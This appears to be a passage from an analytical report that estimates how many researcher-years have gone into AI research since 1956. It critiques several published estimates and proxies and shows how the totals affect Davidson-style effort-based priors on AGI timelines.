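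The model starts with 40 to 60 researchers in 1956, the 10 to 12 Dartmouth participants multiplied by four or five. The number grows by 8 to 15 percent in an ordinary year, by −5 to 10 percent during the two AI winters, which niplav dates to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, and by 15 to 40 percent from 2012. The total is the sum of the yearly headcounts through 2025, so each person counts as a full researcher-year regardless of how much of their time goes to research.

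niplav wrote the model in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with uncertain numbers. It treats a range such as 8 to 15 percent as having a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, and the range for the total is a 90 percent range too.

With every input at its central value, the model gives about 865,000 researcher-years, roughly half of niplav's mean of 1.7 million. The mean is higher because growth compounds, so a growth rate at the top of its range adds far more researchers than one at the bottom removes, and a few very large outcomes raise the average. With niplav's inputs, the total is more likely to be below the mean than above it.

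### A slip in the code

The code for 1994 to 2011 appears to contain a mistake. It lets the field grow at the ordinary rate from 1980 onward, as if the second AI winter had never happened, but the code for 2012 and later includes that winter. The number of researchers therefore almost doubles in 1994 and drops by a third in 2012, the year the deep-learning boom began:

| Year | Researchers as coded | Researchers with the slip corrected |
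|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 958 | 958 |
| 1994 | 1,792 | 1,068 |
| 2011 | 11,311 | 6,737 |
| 2012 | 7,508 | 7,508 |
| 2025 | 165,900 | 165,900 |
| Researcher-years, 1956–2025 | 865,000 | 826,000 |

Correcting the slip lowers the total by only 4 percent, because 91 percent of the corrected total comes from 2012 and later. Almost half of it comes from 2023 to 2025.

The choice of growth rates matters much more. The next table changes one input at a time in the corrected model and keeps the others at their central values:

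| Input | Range | Central value | Total at the low end | Total at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in 1956 | 40 to 60 | 49 | 0.67 million | 1.0 million |
| Growth in ordinary years before 2012 | 8 to 15% | 11.4% | 0.22 million | 3.2 million |
| Growth in AI winters | −5 to 10% | 2.2% | 0.35 million | 2.0 million |
| Growth from 2012 | 15 to 40% | 26.9% | 0.38 million | 2.1 million |

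Most of the researcher-years come from the recent boom, but the growth rate before the boom affects the total most, because it applies to 44 years and determines how many researchers there were when the boom began. The number of people in 1956, the only input niplav could check against a historical record, has the smallest effect.

Two smaller parts of the code don't work as intended. niplav wanted the number of researchers to be less uncertain in the early years and near the present, and the code adds a random error that is largest in the middle decades. But the error is a fixed amount instead of a percentage, so its standard deviation never exceeds about 1.5 percent of the number of researchers. The code also tests whether the field had fewer researchers in 1975 than in 1973. At the central values it had more, 352 compared with 309, because the middle of niplav's range for AI winters is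 slow growth. Slow growth fits Haigh's evidence on the first winter better than a decline does.

### How far to trust it

niplav's inputs are judgements, and the entry cites no data for any of the growth rates. An earlier version that niplav wrote by hand gave 380,000 to 6.3 million researcher-years, with a mean of 1.5 million. For the later one, niplav asked Claude for improvements and then had Squiggle AI, a tool that writes Squiggle code, add the AI winters. The two means are close, but that is weak support for either, since the second model is a revision of the first. The revision also made the range wider. Its top is now 36 times its bottom, compared with 17 times before.

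Publication data partly support niplav's growth rates. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank, cites an OECD study that found AI publications grew by 10 percent a year from 2005 to 2015 and 23 percent a year from 2015 to 2018. Both rates fall within niplav's ranges for roughly those years. But the faster growth covers only three years, and Stanford HAI's count grew by about 9 percent a year from 2013 to 2024. A central rate of 27 percent is therefore hard to justify for the whole period since 2012.

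The early headcounts are the weakest part of niplav's model. At its central values, the whole world did about 10,000 researcher-years of AI research from 1980 to 1993, but commercial expert-systems research in the United States alone probably came to about 20,000. Papers and company staff together suggest that the field did about 100,000 researcher-years in 2012, compared with 7,500 people in the model. To reach 100,000 by then, the field would have had to grow by 18 percent in every ordinary year since 1956, which is above the top of niplav's range.

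The model still reaches a believable 166,000 researchers in 2025 because the fast growth after 2012 makes up for the low starting point. If the number had grown at Davidson's 11 percent from 2012, the model would give only 29,000 researchers in 2025, about as many as Digital Science found in China alone. So niplav's total may be about the right size even though the model places too much of the work in the last few years. The corrected central total of 826,000 is a little over half of 1.5 million, the low end of the estimate from papers, and the mean of 1.7 million is just above that low end.

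A total is also of limited use for niplav's question, because most AI research since 2012 has been on deep learning or closely related methods, so it is poor evidence that people looked hard for an alternative and failed. The work before 2012 is more relevant, and in the corrected model it is only 71,000 researcher-years. Even if the true figure is several times higher, "smart people have tried for 75 years" is a much weaker argument than a total in the millions would suggest.

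### GATE's 50,000 researchers

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model that simulates what happens as AI systems take over more of the work people do. One of its inputs is the amount the world spent on improving AI software at the start of 2025. Nobody publishes that figure, so Epoch AI estimated it from the number of researchers.

Epoch AI started with a 2019 count by Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, who publish an annual survey of the field. They found around 20,000 people who had written machine-learning papers. Epoch AI assumed "for a ballpark figure" that there are 50,000 researchers today and that each earns about $100,000 a year, which makes $5 billion a year. A heading in the appendix gives $10 billion, but the calculation, the table of inputs and a later formula all use $5 billion.

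Epoch AI doesn't explain the increase from 20,000 to 50,000. If it is all growth, the number of researchers grew by about 16 to 20 percent a year, depending on whether the interval was six years or five. Part of the increase could instead be an allowance for people who don't publish. The 20,000 is close to the 22,400 authors that Element AI found at leading conferences in 2018, so it is probably a count of people who publish in selective venues.

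The range for spending runs from one fifth of the central value to five times that value. At $100,000 per researcher, that means 10,000 to 250,000 researchers. The range also has to cover errors in the assumed pay, and $100,000 looks low for the full cost of a researcher. DeepMind spent about $345,000 per employee in 2016. At that rate, 50,000 people would cost about $17 billion, which is still within the range.

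Errors in the rough guess have little effect on the results of *GATE*. Software in the model improves at a rate proportional to research spending raised to the power 0.14, and Epoch AI calibrates the model so that software efficiency initially grows by 70 percent a year, whatever the initial spending. If the world spent only a fifth as much in 2025 as the guess assumes, a given budget in a later year would be five times as large relative to the starting point, and software would improve 5^0.14 = 1.25 times as fast.

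The same error would carry over in full to an estimate of total research effort. If the number of researchers grew steadily at 11 percent a year to reach 50,000, dividing by the growth rate gives about 450,000 researcher-years of past work. If there are 10,000 researchers instead, the total is about 90,000 researcher-years, and if there are 250,000, it is about 2.3 million. Epoch AI did not make this calculation, and the 50,000 figure is a poor basis for it.

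### Computer scientists as a substitute

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, set out to explain why the yearly output of AI papers and patents doubles only every ten years, when computing power doubles about every two. They used a standard formula from economics that combines equipment and workers:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is the field's output in a year, K is the available computing power, L is the number of workers, and A is productivity, which is assumed to vary around a constant level. The exponents come from American national accounts, where employees receive about 80 percent of the income of research and development firms. Computing power doubles five times in ten years, which doubles output if the number of workers stays the same (2^(5 × 0.2) = 2).

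Douglas and Verstyuk estimated the number of AI workers from American census data on people employed as "computer systems analysts and computer scientists" from 1970 to 2022. Many of these people design payroll or booking systems and don't work on AI. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that the series overstates the number of AI workers, but argue that this doesn't matter as long as the error stays proportional to the true number.

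They are right about that. Suppose that 5 percent of the people in the series work on AI, and that this share never changes. The true number of AI workers is then 0.05 × L, and the formula becomes

Y = A × K^0.2 × (0.05 × L)^0.8 = (A × 0.05^0.8) × K^0.2 × L^0.8

The factor 0.05^0.8, or about 0.09, is the same every year. Since Douglas and Verstyuk choose the average level of A to make the formula fit the output data, their fitted value absorbs this factor. On a logarithmic chart, the error moves the whole curve up or down without changing its slope, which is what they wanted to explain.

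Adding up the same series would not give a reliable total of researcher-years. If only one in 20 of the people in the series worked on AI, the total would be 20 times too high, and the formula could still fit decades of data well.

Their argument also fails if AI's share of these jobs changed. If the share rose from 2 percent in 1970 to 10 percent in 2022, the number of AI workers grew about 3 percentage points a year faster than the series. MIRI, the institute that published Sinick and Muehlhauser's 2014 study, found that AI's share of computer science papers was about constant from 1990 to 2010, so assuming a constant share of jobs may be reasonable for those years. It is much less reasonable after 2010. Douglas and Verstyuk themselves think AI's share of computing power has risen, because Nvidia's revenue went from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent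 in 2022. AI's share of computer scientists probably rose over that period too.

Growth in their labour series slowed substantially after 2000, while the number of AI papers in most databases kept growing fast. This is another sign that the series mostly tracks ordinary computing jobs. It would be a bad proxy for AI even if used only to estimate growth.

Two of their side results help in estimating total research effort. Real pay in these occupations has kept a constant lead over average pay since 1970, which they take as support for ignoring changes in workforce skill. The AI winters also don't stand out as exceptions to their formula. This and the paper counts make it doubtful that niplav needed a separate growth rate for the winters.

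### Studies of research productivity

Another group of studies measures research effort to test whether progress is getting harder. These studies follow *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The economist Tamay Besiroglu applied the same approach to machine learning in a 2020 study, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* The approach requires only the growth rate of research effort, so it can use an index that starts at 1 instead of a count of researchers. An eighteenfold rise in such an index could be from 100 people to 1,800 or from 10,000 to 180,000.

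Besiroglu returned to the problem with Ege Erdil and Anson Ho in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They estimated the returns to research effort in several kinds of software, including reinforcement learning and computer vision, where algorithms became twice as efficient every nine months from 2012 to 2022. They measured effort by counting how many different people had written papers on each subject listed in OpenAlex, and selected the papers by combining several of the catalogue's topic labels. They warn that their results are sensitive to their measure of effort.

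The simplest way to estimate the returns is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish, a chess program, efficiency rose by 55 percent a year and effort by 23 percent, which gives returns of about 2.4. A more careful statistical fit gave 0.8. Effort here is the number of tests that Stockfish's distributed testing platform completed each day, so it measures computing rather than people. Chess programmers kept an unusually complete record of these tests, but converting it into researcher-years would require knowing how many people designed them.

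*Estimating Idea Production* also cautions against treating researcher-years as the cause of progress. Erdil and his colleagues re-examined American data on researchers and economy-wide productivity from 1948 to 2014, and couldn't show with statistical confidence that the number of researchers had any effect on productivity. The two series are so closely correlated that 67 years of data carry about as much information as three independent observations. Douglas and Verstyuk concede that their several decades of yearly figures are also a small sample.

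Counting authors in one subject also misses people in neighbouring subjects who contribute to the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) criticises a study by Ho and Whitfill that measures research labour by the number of people who have published in a subject. Leaving out the neighbouring subjects skews the estimate unless their numbers grow at the same rate. Suppose efficiency grows by 60 percent a year and the number of authors in the subject by 20 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of 3. If including a faster-growing neighbouring subject raises the growth in authors to 30 percent, the returns fall to 2.

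Companies can also make author counts misleading. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* reports that five large American technology companies published AI papers at a roughly constant rate from 2013 to 2019, while their job postings for people with machine-learning research skills rose more than sevenfold. Job postings are a poor measure of staff numbers, but a proxy series based on these companies' papers would have shown almost no growth while they were clearly hiring.

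### The estimates side by side

Only niplav offers a total for the whole period. The other sources' figures differ in scope as well as size, so averaging them would make no sense. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, assume that research effort at frontier labs triples each year, but their measure includes computing power and covers a small part of the field.

| Source | Scope | Period | Current researchers | Growth per year | Total researcher-years |
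|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| niplav | AI research, without a definition | 1956–2025 | 166,000 in 2025, at central values | 8–15%; −5–10% in AI winters; 15–40% from 2012 | 150,000–5.4 million; mean 1.7 million |
| *GATE* | People who improve AI software | Start of 2025 | 50,000; 10,000–250,000 at constant pay | Not given | Not given |
| Douglas and Verstyuk | American computer scientists and systems analysts | 1970–2022 | Not given for AI | Not given for AI | Not given |
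| *Estimating Idea Production* | Authors in selected kinds of software research | Varies by subject | Not given for AI as a whole | Varies by subject | Not given |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Frontier labs, including their computing power | Recent years | Not given | About threefold | Not given |
| MIRI | Authors listed under AI in one index | Up to 2014 | Not given; 260,000 authors, past and present | Not given for researchers | Not given |

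## Why the total is uncertain by more than a factor of ten

No published source divides the total by period, and nobody has counted the effort in each period directly. This report calculates the breakdown in the table below from figures in the earlier sections. Each period runs from the middle of its first year to the middle of its last. The calculation uses the same series of papers as before and assumes that the number of papers kept growing by about 9 percent a year after 2024.

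| Period | Low | Central | High | Share of central total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1980 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.5% |
| 1980–1993 | 25,000 | 140,000 | 310,000 | 3% |
| 1993–2012 | 210,000 | 900,000 | 1.8 million | 21% |
| 2012–2022 | 340,000 | 1.85 million | 3.6 million | 42% |
| 2022–2026 | 240,000 | 1.45 million | 2.9 million | 33% |
| Total researcher-years | 820,000 | 4.4 million | 8.7 million | 100% |

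In the central column, each paper up to 2012 counts as one researcher-year, and commercial expert-systems research worldwide adds another 30,000. The number of company researchers, counted separately from 2012, rises from 25,000 that year to 100,000 in 2022 and then by 15 percent a year. Each paper from anyone else still counts as one researcher-year.

The high column counts two researcher-years per paper, uses the high estimates of company staff, and includes all the work of 1980s knowledge engineers. The low column is based on the roughly 100,000 active researchers implied by Digital Science's figure for China, assuming they spend 60 percent of their time on research. That gives a little under a quarter of a researcher-year per paper in 2024, and the column uses the same ratio for every year.

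The high total is more than ten times the low one, though neither is very believable for broad AI. The high column implies about 720,000 researcher-years in 2024, almost as many as Zeki's whole headcount after adjusting for China. The low column implies about 51,000 for the whole field in 2022, only slightly more than the low estimate for companies alone. The low column makes more sense as a count of people who regularly publish AI research.

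### Do the proxies agree?

Papers, money, doctorates and staff should all point to a similar number of researchers in a given year. The next table compares them at three dates:

| Evidence | About 1985 | 2012 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, worldwide | 2,900–12,000 | 47,000–190,000 | 110,000–440,000 |
| AI doctorates, worldwide | 1,500–1,800 | 12,000–14,000 | 26,000–31,000 |
| Company researchers, worldwide | 2,900 | 8,000–40,000 | 50,000–200,000 |
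| US public money | 270–460 | 250–330 | no independent figure |

The figures based on papers assume that each paper took 0.5 to 2 researcher-years. The figures based on doctorates extend the earlier North American example to the whole world, assuming that careers last 10 to 20 years and that North America awards a quarter of the world's AI doctorates.

The 1985 figures for public money come from *Information Technology R&D*, a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The study put federal spending on AI before Strategic Computing at 27 to 35 million dollars a year, more than half of it from DARPA. At the 1983 cost of 75,000 to 100,000 dollars per researcher-year, this paid for 270 to 460 researchers.

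The same study also allows an estimate from headcounts. About 60 professors worked at the top American universities in the three subfields with the best commercial prospects (expert systems, language and vision), and AI professors supervised about ten graduate students each. If students spent 60 percent of their time on research and professors 40 percent, together they did about 380 researcher-years of work a year. This is close to the amount of work the federal money would pay for, which makes sense because the government was the main sponsor of these laboratories.

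The top universities were producing about 30 doctorates a year in those subfields. The earlier example, which assumed steady growth of 8 percent a year, implies about 45 AI doctorates in the US and Canada in 1985, which is reasonably consistent with that figure. But 600 students would produce about 80 doctorates a year at the 2025 ratio of students to doctorates. Many of the students had probably just arrived or were taking master's degrees.

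For 1985, estimates based on papers give far more researchers than estimates based on federal money, mainly because the papers come from the whole world and from many laboratories outside the small group of top universities. American companies add about 2,000 researcher-years to the 380 at those universities, for a total of about 2,400. If the United States had a third of the world's researchers, the world total was about 7,000, well within the range estimated from papers.

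Even two counts of the same government's spending can disagree. Excluding Strategic Computing, Goldstein's series gives 57 million dollars for 1984, about twice the Office of Technology Assessment's figure. The office's figure for industry is even less certain. The office describes 66 to 75 million dollars in 1983 as industry's spending on AI products in one place and as sales of those products in another, and it warns that many experts would reject the broad definition behind the figure.

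By 2012 the largest disagreement is between estimates based on papers and estimates based on doctorates. The lowest estimate from papers is more than three times the highest from doctorates, and the gap is about the same in 2022. Most of the gap comes from researchers without AI doctorates. Correcting for this would require knowing how many of them there were each year, but the Taulbee Survey counts only graduates.

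Spending figures are almost useless as a check for years after the 1980s. The 2012 figure is based on MIRI's estimate of 56 million dollars for one National Science Foundation programme in 2011, which leaves out DARPA, the Navy's research office, companies and every other country. For recent years, the 5 billion dollars in *GATE* can't serve as a check because Epoch AI calculated it from a guessed number of researchers.

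The estimates based on company staff and on papers overlap in 2022 if companies published much less per researcher than universities did. There is some direct evidence that they did. The RAND Forecasting Initiative found that the number of researchers with machine-learning skills at five large American companies rose by 27 percent in the year to June 2020. If these companies kept publishing roughly the same number of papers a year as before, papers per researcher fell by about a fifth that year.

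### Four sources of error

The definition of AI is the largest source of uncertainty. Core AI had at most a quarter as many papers as broad AI in 2024, while AI with its users had about 2.4 times as many as broad AI in 2021. A forecaster who picks a less suitable definition could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

Definitions of a researcher can differ even more. According to BetaKit, Element AI's 2020 survey found 477,956 people working in the AI industry, of whom 61 percent turned AI into products, 38 percent did engineering and 1 percent did research. That makes about 4,800 researchers, or 186,000 if engineers count too. The survey found 367 researchers in Canada, and BetaKit reports that Element AI's search two years earlier had found 1,154 there, but the number of AI researchers in Canada had surely not fallen by two thirds.

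Mistakes in sorting papers add much less uncertainty than the choice of definition. The *2021 AI Index Report* puts the accuracy of its Scopus data at 84 percent. Even if every error were in the same direction, the count would change far less than it does between core and broad definitions of AI.

The number of researcher-years per paper could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, an uncertainty of about a factor of two either way. It has probably changed over time. *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the average number of authors per paper rose from about two in 2000 to about four in the later years of its data, which end in 2019. That could mean up to twice as much labour per paper.

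The size and timing of this rise depend on the sample. The data behind that result grow from 91 papers in 2000 to over 16,000 in 2019, about 31 percent a year, so much of that growth must come from better coverage. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) found a smaller rise in 9,734 papers, from about 2.8 authors per paper in 2008 to 3.3 in 2017. If every paper before 2012 took half as much work as assumed in the central column, the total would be about 12 percent lower.

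The share of time spent on research matters mainly when an estimate starts from a headcount. The earlier guesses were 40 percent for professors, 60 percent for doctoral students and 100 percent for research staff. The average across these groups could be anywhere between 40 and 100 percent, so it is uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 either way.

Coverage of countries is a smaller problem, at least for now. Zeki leaves out China, but a forecaster can correct for that using China's share of papers. The correction is imperfect because Stanford HAI could not identify a country for 39 percent of the papers from 2024. Ten countries produced more than 70 percent of AI articles from 2013 to 2022, according to *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (2023), so good figures for those ten would be enough to estimate the rest fairly well. An uncertainty of a factor of 1.2 either way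 seems reasonable.

Country coverage has a larger effect on measured growth. South Korea's AI articles almost sextupled over those years, while the American share of the world total fell, so a series for the United States alone would understate how fast the field grew. Doctorates also make poor national series because many researchers work for employers based outside the country where they earned their PhD. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that this was true of about a third of the 22,400 conference authors in Element AI's 2019 count.

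### How the errors combine

Researcher-years are a product of several uncertain numbers, so their errors multiply. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and independent errors on a logarithmic scale combine in quadrature. In other words, one squares each of them, adds the squares and takes the square root. If the factors are uncertain by f₁, f₂ and so on in either direction, then

combined factor = e^√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …)

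Multiplying four factors that are each uncertain threefold gives a combined uncertainty of √4 × ln 3 = 2 ln 3 on a log scale, or ninefold in either direction, if the errors are independent, because independent errors usually cancel partly. If all four factors are off by threefold in the same direction, the total is off by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

The actual errors in AI are less even. An estimate from papers doesn't need a separate adjustment for time, because the conversion factor already gives full-time researcher-years. An estimate from a headcount needs the adjustment for time but no conversion from papers:

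| Starting point | Errors to combine | Either way | Top to bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Definition 3, conversion 2, countries 1.2 | 3.7 | 14-fold |
| Headcount | Definition 3, time 1.6, countries 1.2 | 3.3 | 11-fold |
| Papers, with the definition fixed | Conversion 2, countries 1.2 | 2.0 | 4-fold |

Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from disagreement about what to count. Better data could narrow the range for broad AI, but whether a dentist who trains an image classifier counts as an AI researcher is a matter of definition.

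The assumption of independence is only roughly right. A wide definition includes many papers that involved little AI work, so it should be paired with a lower conversion factor, and the two errors partly cancel. But someone who prefers a large total can choose the high value for every factor, which for papers gives 3 × 2 × 1.2 = 7.2 times the central estimate.

*Measurement in AI Policy* advises researchers to combine several data sources. This works best when the sources have different errors, and some of these don't. The estimates of company researchers from papers and from Element AI's LinkedIn search use different data, but the central doctorate and LinkedIn figures both depend on guesses about how many researchers lack a doctorate. Some of the agreement between proxies also comes from choosing guesses that make them agree.

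### Which mistakes matter

In all three columns of the table by period, about 4 percent of the work took place before 1993 and between 71 and 76 percent after 2012. These shares vary much less than the totals because changing the amount of work per paper affects every period in the same proportion. The shares depend on growth rates, however. With a coding error corrected, niplav's model has almost the same total as the low column but places 58 percent of the work between 2022 and 2025.

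Errors about the early decades hardly affect the total. The central column has about 4,000 researcher-years for the 1960s. If the true figure were ten times as high, the total would rise by less than 1 percent. Even badly undercounting Soviet institutes, missing theses and forgotten military projects would therefore make little difference.

A twofold error about 2022 is far more serious. The central estimate for that year is 293,000 researchers. If there were twice as many and the growth rates are right, the figures for all other years double too, and so does the total. If only the figures since 2012 need doubling, the total rises by about three quarters. Halving those figures instead lowers it by 38 percent.

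Growth rates matter less as long as the estimate starts from a recent count. If the number of papers grew by 14 percent a year from 1993 to 2012, as it did in Scopus from 2000 to 2019, and the 2012 figure is unchanged, the central total falls by only about 6 percent. Growth in the last few years is also uncertain. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the number of authors in five subfields rose from 2015 to a peak in 2023. The peak may only reflect slow indexing of newer papers, but if the number of researchers did stop growing in 2023, the central total falls by about 4 percent.

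niplav's model starts in 1956 and works forward, so starting with ten times as many people would make its total ten times as large. Errors in its growth rates also build up over the decades. A forecaster can avoid both problems by counting today's researchers as carefully as possible and working backward.

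## What growth after 2012 does to effort-based trial counts

How strongly the long wait for AGI suggests that it is hard to build depends on what a forecaster counts as one failed attempt.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) compared several ways of counting trials. He asked how likely AGI would seem to someone isolated from the world since 1956 who knew only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI yet. This person would know nothing about what AI systems can do, so Davidson treats the answer as a starting point to adjust using other evidence.

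### How failures lower the estimate

Davidson calls each attempt a trial and assumes that every trial has the same chance of producing AGI. Nobody knows that chance, so he starts with a guess and lowers it after each failure. His central guess for a calendar year is 1/300, which he based on how often researchers have reached comparably ambitious goals. After n failed trials, the estimated chance that the next one succeeds is

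1 / (300 + n)

Laplace's rule of succession, the textbook version of this method, starts with a 1/2 chance of success on the first trial. Davidson rejects this because it would have implied a 91 percent chance of AGI within ten years of Dartmouth.

If T trials have failed, the chance that at least one of the next D succeeds is

P = D / (299 + T + D)

Davidson counted 64 failed years from the end of 1956 to the end of 2020 and forecast the 16 years to the end of 2036. That gives a probability of 16/379, or 4.2 percent. With no past failures, the formula would give 5.1 percent. The estimate is low mostly because of the first guess, since the 64 failed years reduce it by less than a fifth.

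The formula also depends on how much the forecaster trusts that guess. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), 100 failures lower the estimated chance of success from 1/100 to 1/200 with Davidson's usual setting. A forecaster who trusts the first guess more might lower it only to 1/110.

### Years, researcher-years and percentages

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1957, when a few dozen people worked on AI, the same weight as 2025. The obvious alternative is to count each researcher-year as one trial, whenever it occurred.

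Davidson thinks equal-weight trials lead to unreasonable forecasts when effort grows exponentially. Suppose cumulative effort grows by 11 percent a year and is already far larger than anyone first thought necessary. The coming year then adds 0.11 trials for every past failure, so the chance of success is about 0.11/1.11, or 10 percent. The chance stays at about 10 percent each year, even after a thousand years of failure.

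He prefers proportional trials, each of which is a 1 percent increase in cumulative effort. After a field has done 1,000 researcher-years of work, the next trial takes 10 more, and after a million it takes 10,000.

The idea behind proportional trials is that progress usually gets harder. In a common economic model of research, the level of technology (A) depends on cumulative effort (R) like this:

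A = c × R^m

Here c and m are constants, so every 1 percent increase in R raises A by a fixed percentage. Davidson also assumes that each 1 percent improvement in the technology has the same chance of producing AGI. That assumption is a judgement about how uncertain people should be. He doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI will take, whereas equal-weight trials would put almost all the probability within one or two orders of magnitude.

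A field that grows at a steady rate does the same number of proportional trials every year. At 4.3 percent growth it does about four, and at 11 percent about ten.

### From 4 percent to 8 percent

Davidson needed a chance of success for each proportional trial. He assumed that the calendar-year forecast is right for a field growing at an ordinary rate, and took 4.3 percent as that rate, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014. A field that grows faster than this gets more trials per year, by a factor of

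k = ln(1 + AI's growth rate) / ln(1.043)

The forecast then works as if each calendar year were k years long:

P = kD / (299 + k(T + D))

Davidson's 11 percent growth rate for AI comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2019*, which found that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by 11.4 percent a year over 20 years. This makes k = ln(1.11)/ln(1.043) = 2.48, so the 16 future years count as 39.7 trials and all 80 years as 198.3. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 39.7/497.3, or 8 percent, almost twice the calendar-year figure.

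The formula also comes very close to the results Davidson published for the range of growth rates in his sources:

| Growth in AI research | k | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| 7% | 1.61 | 6.0% |
| 11% | 2.48 | 8.0% |
| 16% | 3.53 | 9.7% |
| 21% | 4.53 | 11.0% |

The chance rises much more slowly than the growth rate because faster growth means more failed trials in the past as well as more trials to come. No constant growth rate, however high, could push the chance above 16/80, or 20 percent.

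The 4.3 percent growth rate for American research matters as much as AI's own growth rate. Davidson points out that large fields dominate an average for all American research, and that smaller fields may typically grow faster. When he used 8.6 percent instead, the central result fell from about 8 percent to 5.1 percent. The AI rate is also based on counts of papers, while the rate for American research is based on spending divided by pay.

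These forecasts date from 2021, and growth since then has been close to what Davidson assumed. Using the 9 percent annual growth in Stanford HAI's paper count would give 7.1 percent. In the central estimate of 4.4 million researcher-years, cumulative effort grew by 10.6 percent a year from 2012 to 2026. Frontier labs roughly tripled their staff each year, but those staff are a small part of the field.

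The figure also falls as years pass without AGI. With 11 percent growth and no AGI by the end of 2025, the formula gives a 5.5 percent chance of AGI in the 11 years to 2036. That doesn't make 5.5 percent a sensible forecast today, because the method leaves out what people have learned from the AI systems built since 2021.

### Counting trials since 2012

The share of trials that are recent depends heavily on how a trial is defined. The table below applies each definition to niplav's model, with the error in its code corrected and every input at its central value. It covers the end of 1956 to the end of 2025, so the last year is a projection.

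| Trial | Total | Since the end of 2012 | Share since 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 69 | 13 | 19% |
| Equal-weight | 826,000 | 748,000 | 90% |
| Proportional, ignoring work before 1956 | 978 | 236 | 24% |
| Proportional, including earlier work | 749 | 236 | 31% |

Proportional trials are much closer to calendar years than to researcher-years. In niplav's estimates, cumulative effort grew about tenfold after 2012, which is a lot for 13 years, but it had already grown at least 160-fold by then. A tenfold increase contains the same number of proportional trials whether effort grows from 50 researcher-years to 500 or from 80,000 to 800,000.

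The proportional share depends on the starting stock, meaning the work done by the end of 1956. niplav's model has 49 researcher-years in its first year and none before. But if the field had already been growing for a long time at niplav's early rate, the L/g relation implies a stock of about 480 researcher-years. Starting from the larger stock removes more than 200 early trials and leaves the recent ones unchanged. Davidson has to assume some earlier work, because growth from zero would contain infinitely many 1 percent increases.

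A constant error in the total has no effect on proportional trials. If every year's effort, including the starting stock, is really ten times as high, all the ratios stay the same. The low, central and high estimates of research effort come close to this:

| Estimate | Researcher-years by 2012 | By 2026 | Equal-weight trials, 2012–2026 | Proportional trials, 2012–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 240,000 | 820,000 | 580,000 | 123 |
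| Central | 1.06 million | 4.36 million | 3.3 million | 142 |
| High | 2.15 million | 8.65 million | 6.5 million | 140 |

The number of equal-weight trials varies elevenfold, while the number of proportional trials varies by about 15 percent. A forecaster who uses proportional trials can therefore ignore most of the disagreement about who counts as an AI researcher, as long as they use the same definition throughout.

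The low estimate and niplav's model have similar totals, but niplav's model has nearly twice as many proportional trials since 2012 because it assumes much faster growth.

With equal-weight trials, the total affects the forecast directly. Suppose someone thought in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within the first 10 million researcher-years. If people have done 4.36 million so far and effort keeps growing by 10 percent a year, the next ten years will add about 7.5 million, and the chance of AGI in that time is 34 percent. If past and future effort are both scaled down to match the low total, with the same growth rate, the chance is only 11 percent.

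### When growth speeds up

Davidson's formula assumes that AI research has always grown at the same rate. In a note, he says that slower growth in the past would change his results "not by too much", and that forecasters should use the rate they expect in the future.

A fairly extreme example tests this. Suppose annual effort grew by 7 percent a year until 2012 and by 21 percent a year after that. Cumulative effort responds slowly, because one larger year adds little to decades of earlier work:

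| Year | Growth in annual effort | Growth in cumulative effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 7% | 7% |
| 2013 | 21% | 7.5% |
| 2017 | 21% | 11.4% |
| 2021 | 21% | 15.1% |
| 2029 | 21% | 19.3% |
| 2036 | 21% | 20.5% |

Nine years after the change, cumulative effort is still growing by only 15 percent a year. Because the number of proportional trials depends on cumulative effort, a hiring boom at first produces fewer trials than you would expect from the headcount.

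To get the forecast, it is easiest to count 4.3 percent increases in cumulative effort, because Davidson's assumptions give each of these the same first chance, 1/300, as a calendar year:

| Growth in annual effort | Increases by 2020 | Increases from 2020 to 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% throughout | 103 | 26 | 6.0% |
| 21% throughout | 290 | 72 | 11.0% |
| 7% to 2012, then 21% | 110 | 65 | 13.7% |

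The field that sped up has a better chance of success between 2020 and 2036 than the one that always grew by 21 percent. It gets slightly fewer trials in that period, but it had far fewer failures before 2020. A late boom therefore weakens the argument that the long wait so far makes success soon unlikely.

Davidson's claim holds up reasonably well. Using the future growth rate for the whole period gives a forecast of 11 percent instead of 14, an error of about a fifth, and the forecast depends on guesses much rougher than that. In a milder case from his note, where growth rises from 11 to 16 percent in 2020, the formula gives 9.7 percent. It gives the same result if growth is 16 percent throughout, because the missing failures and the missing future trials cancel out.

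The extreme example also overstates what happened in AI. The field had roughly 108,000 researchers in 2012 by the central estimate, and growth of 21 percent a year would bring that to more than 10 million by 2036. Paper counts don't show such a jump either, since they grew faster before 1995 than after 2012.

A slowdown would also take time to show up. If the number of researchers stopped growing in 2026, cumulative effort would still grow by about 10 percent the following year, and by about 5 percent a year a decade later. With equal-weight trials, each of those years would count the same.

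### Objections to counting effort

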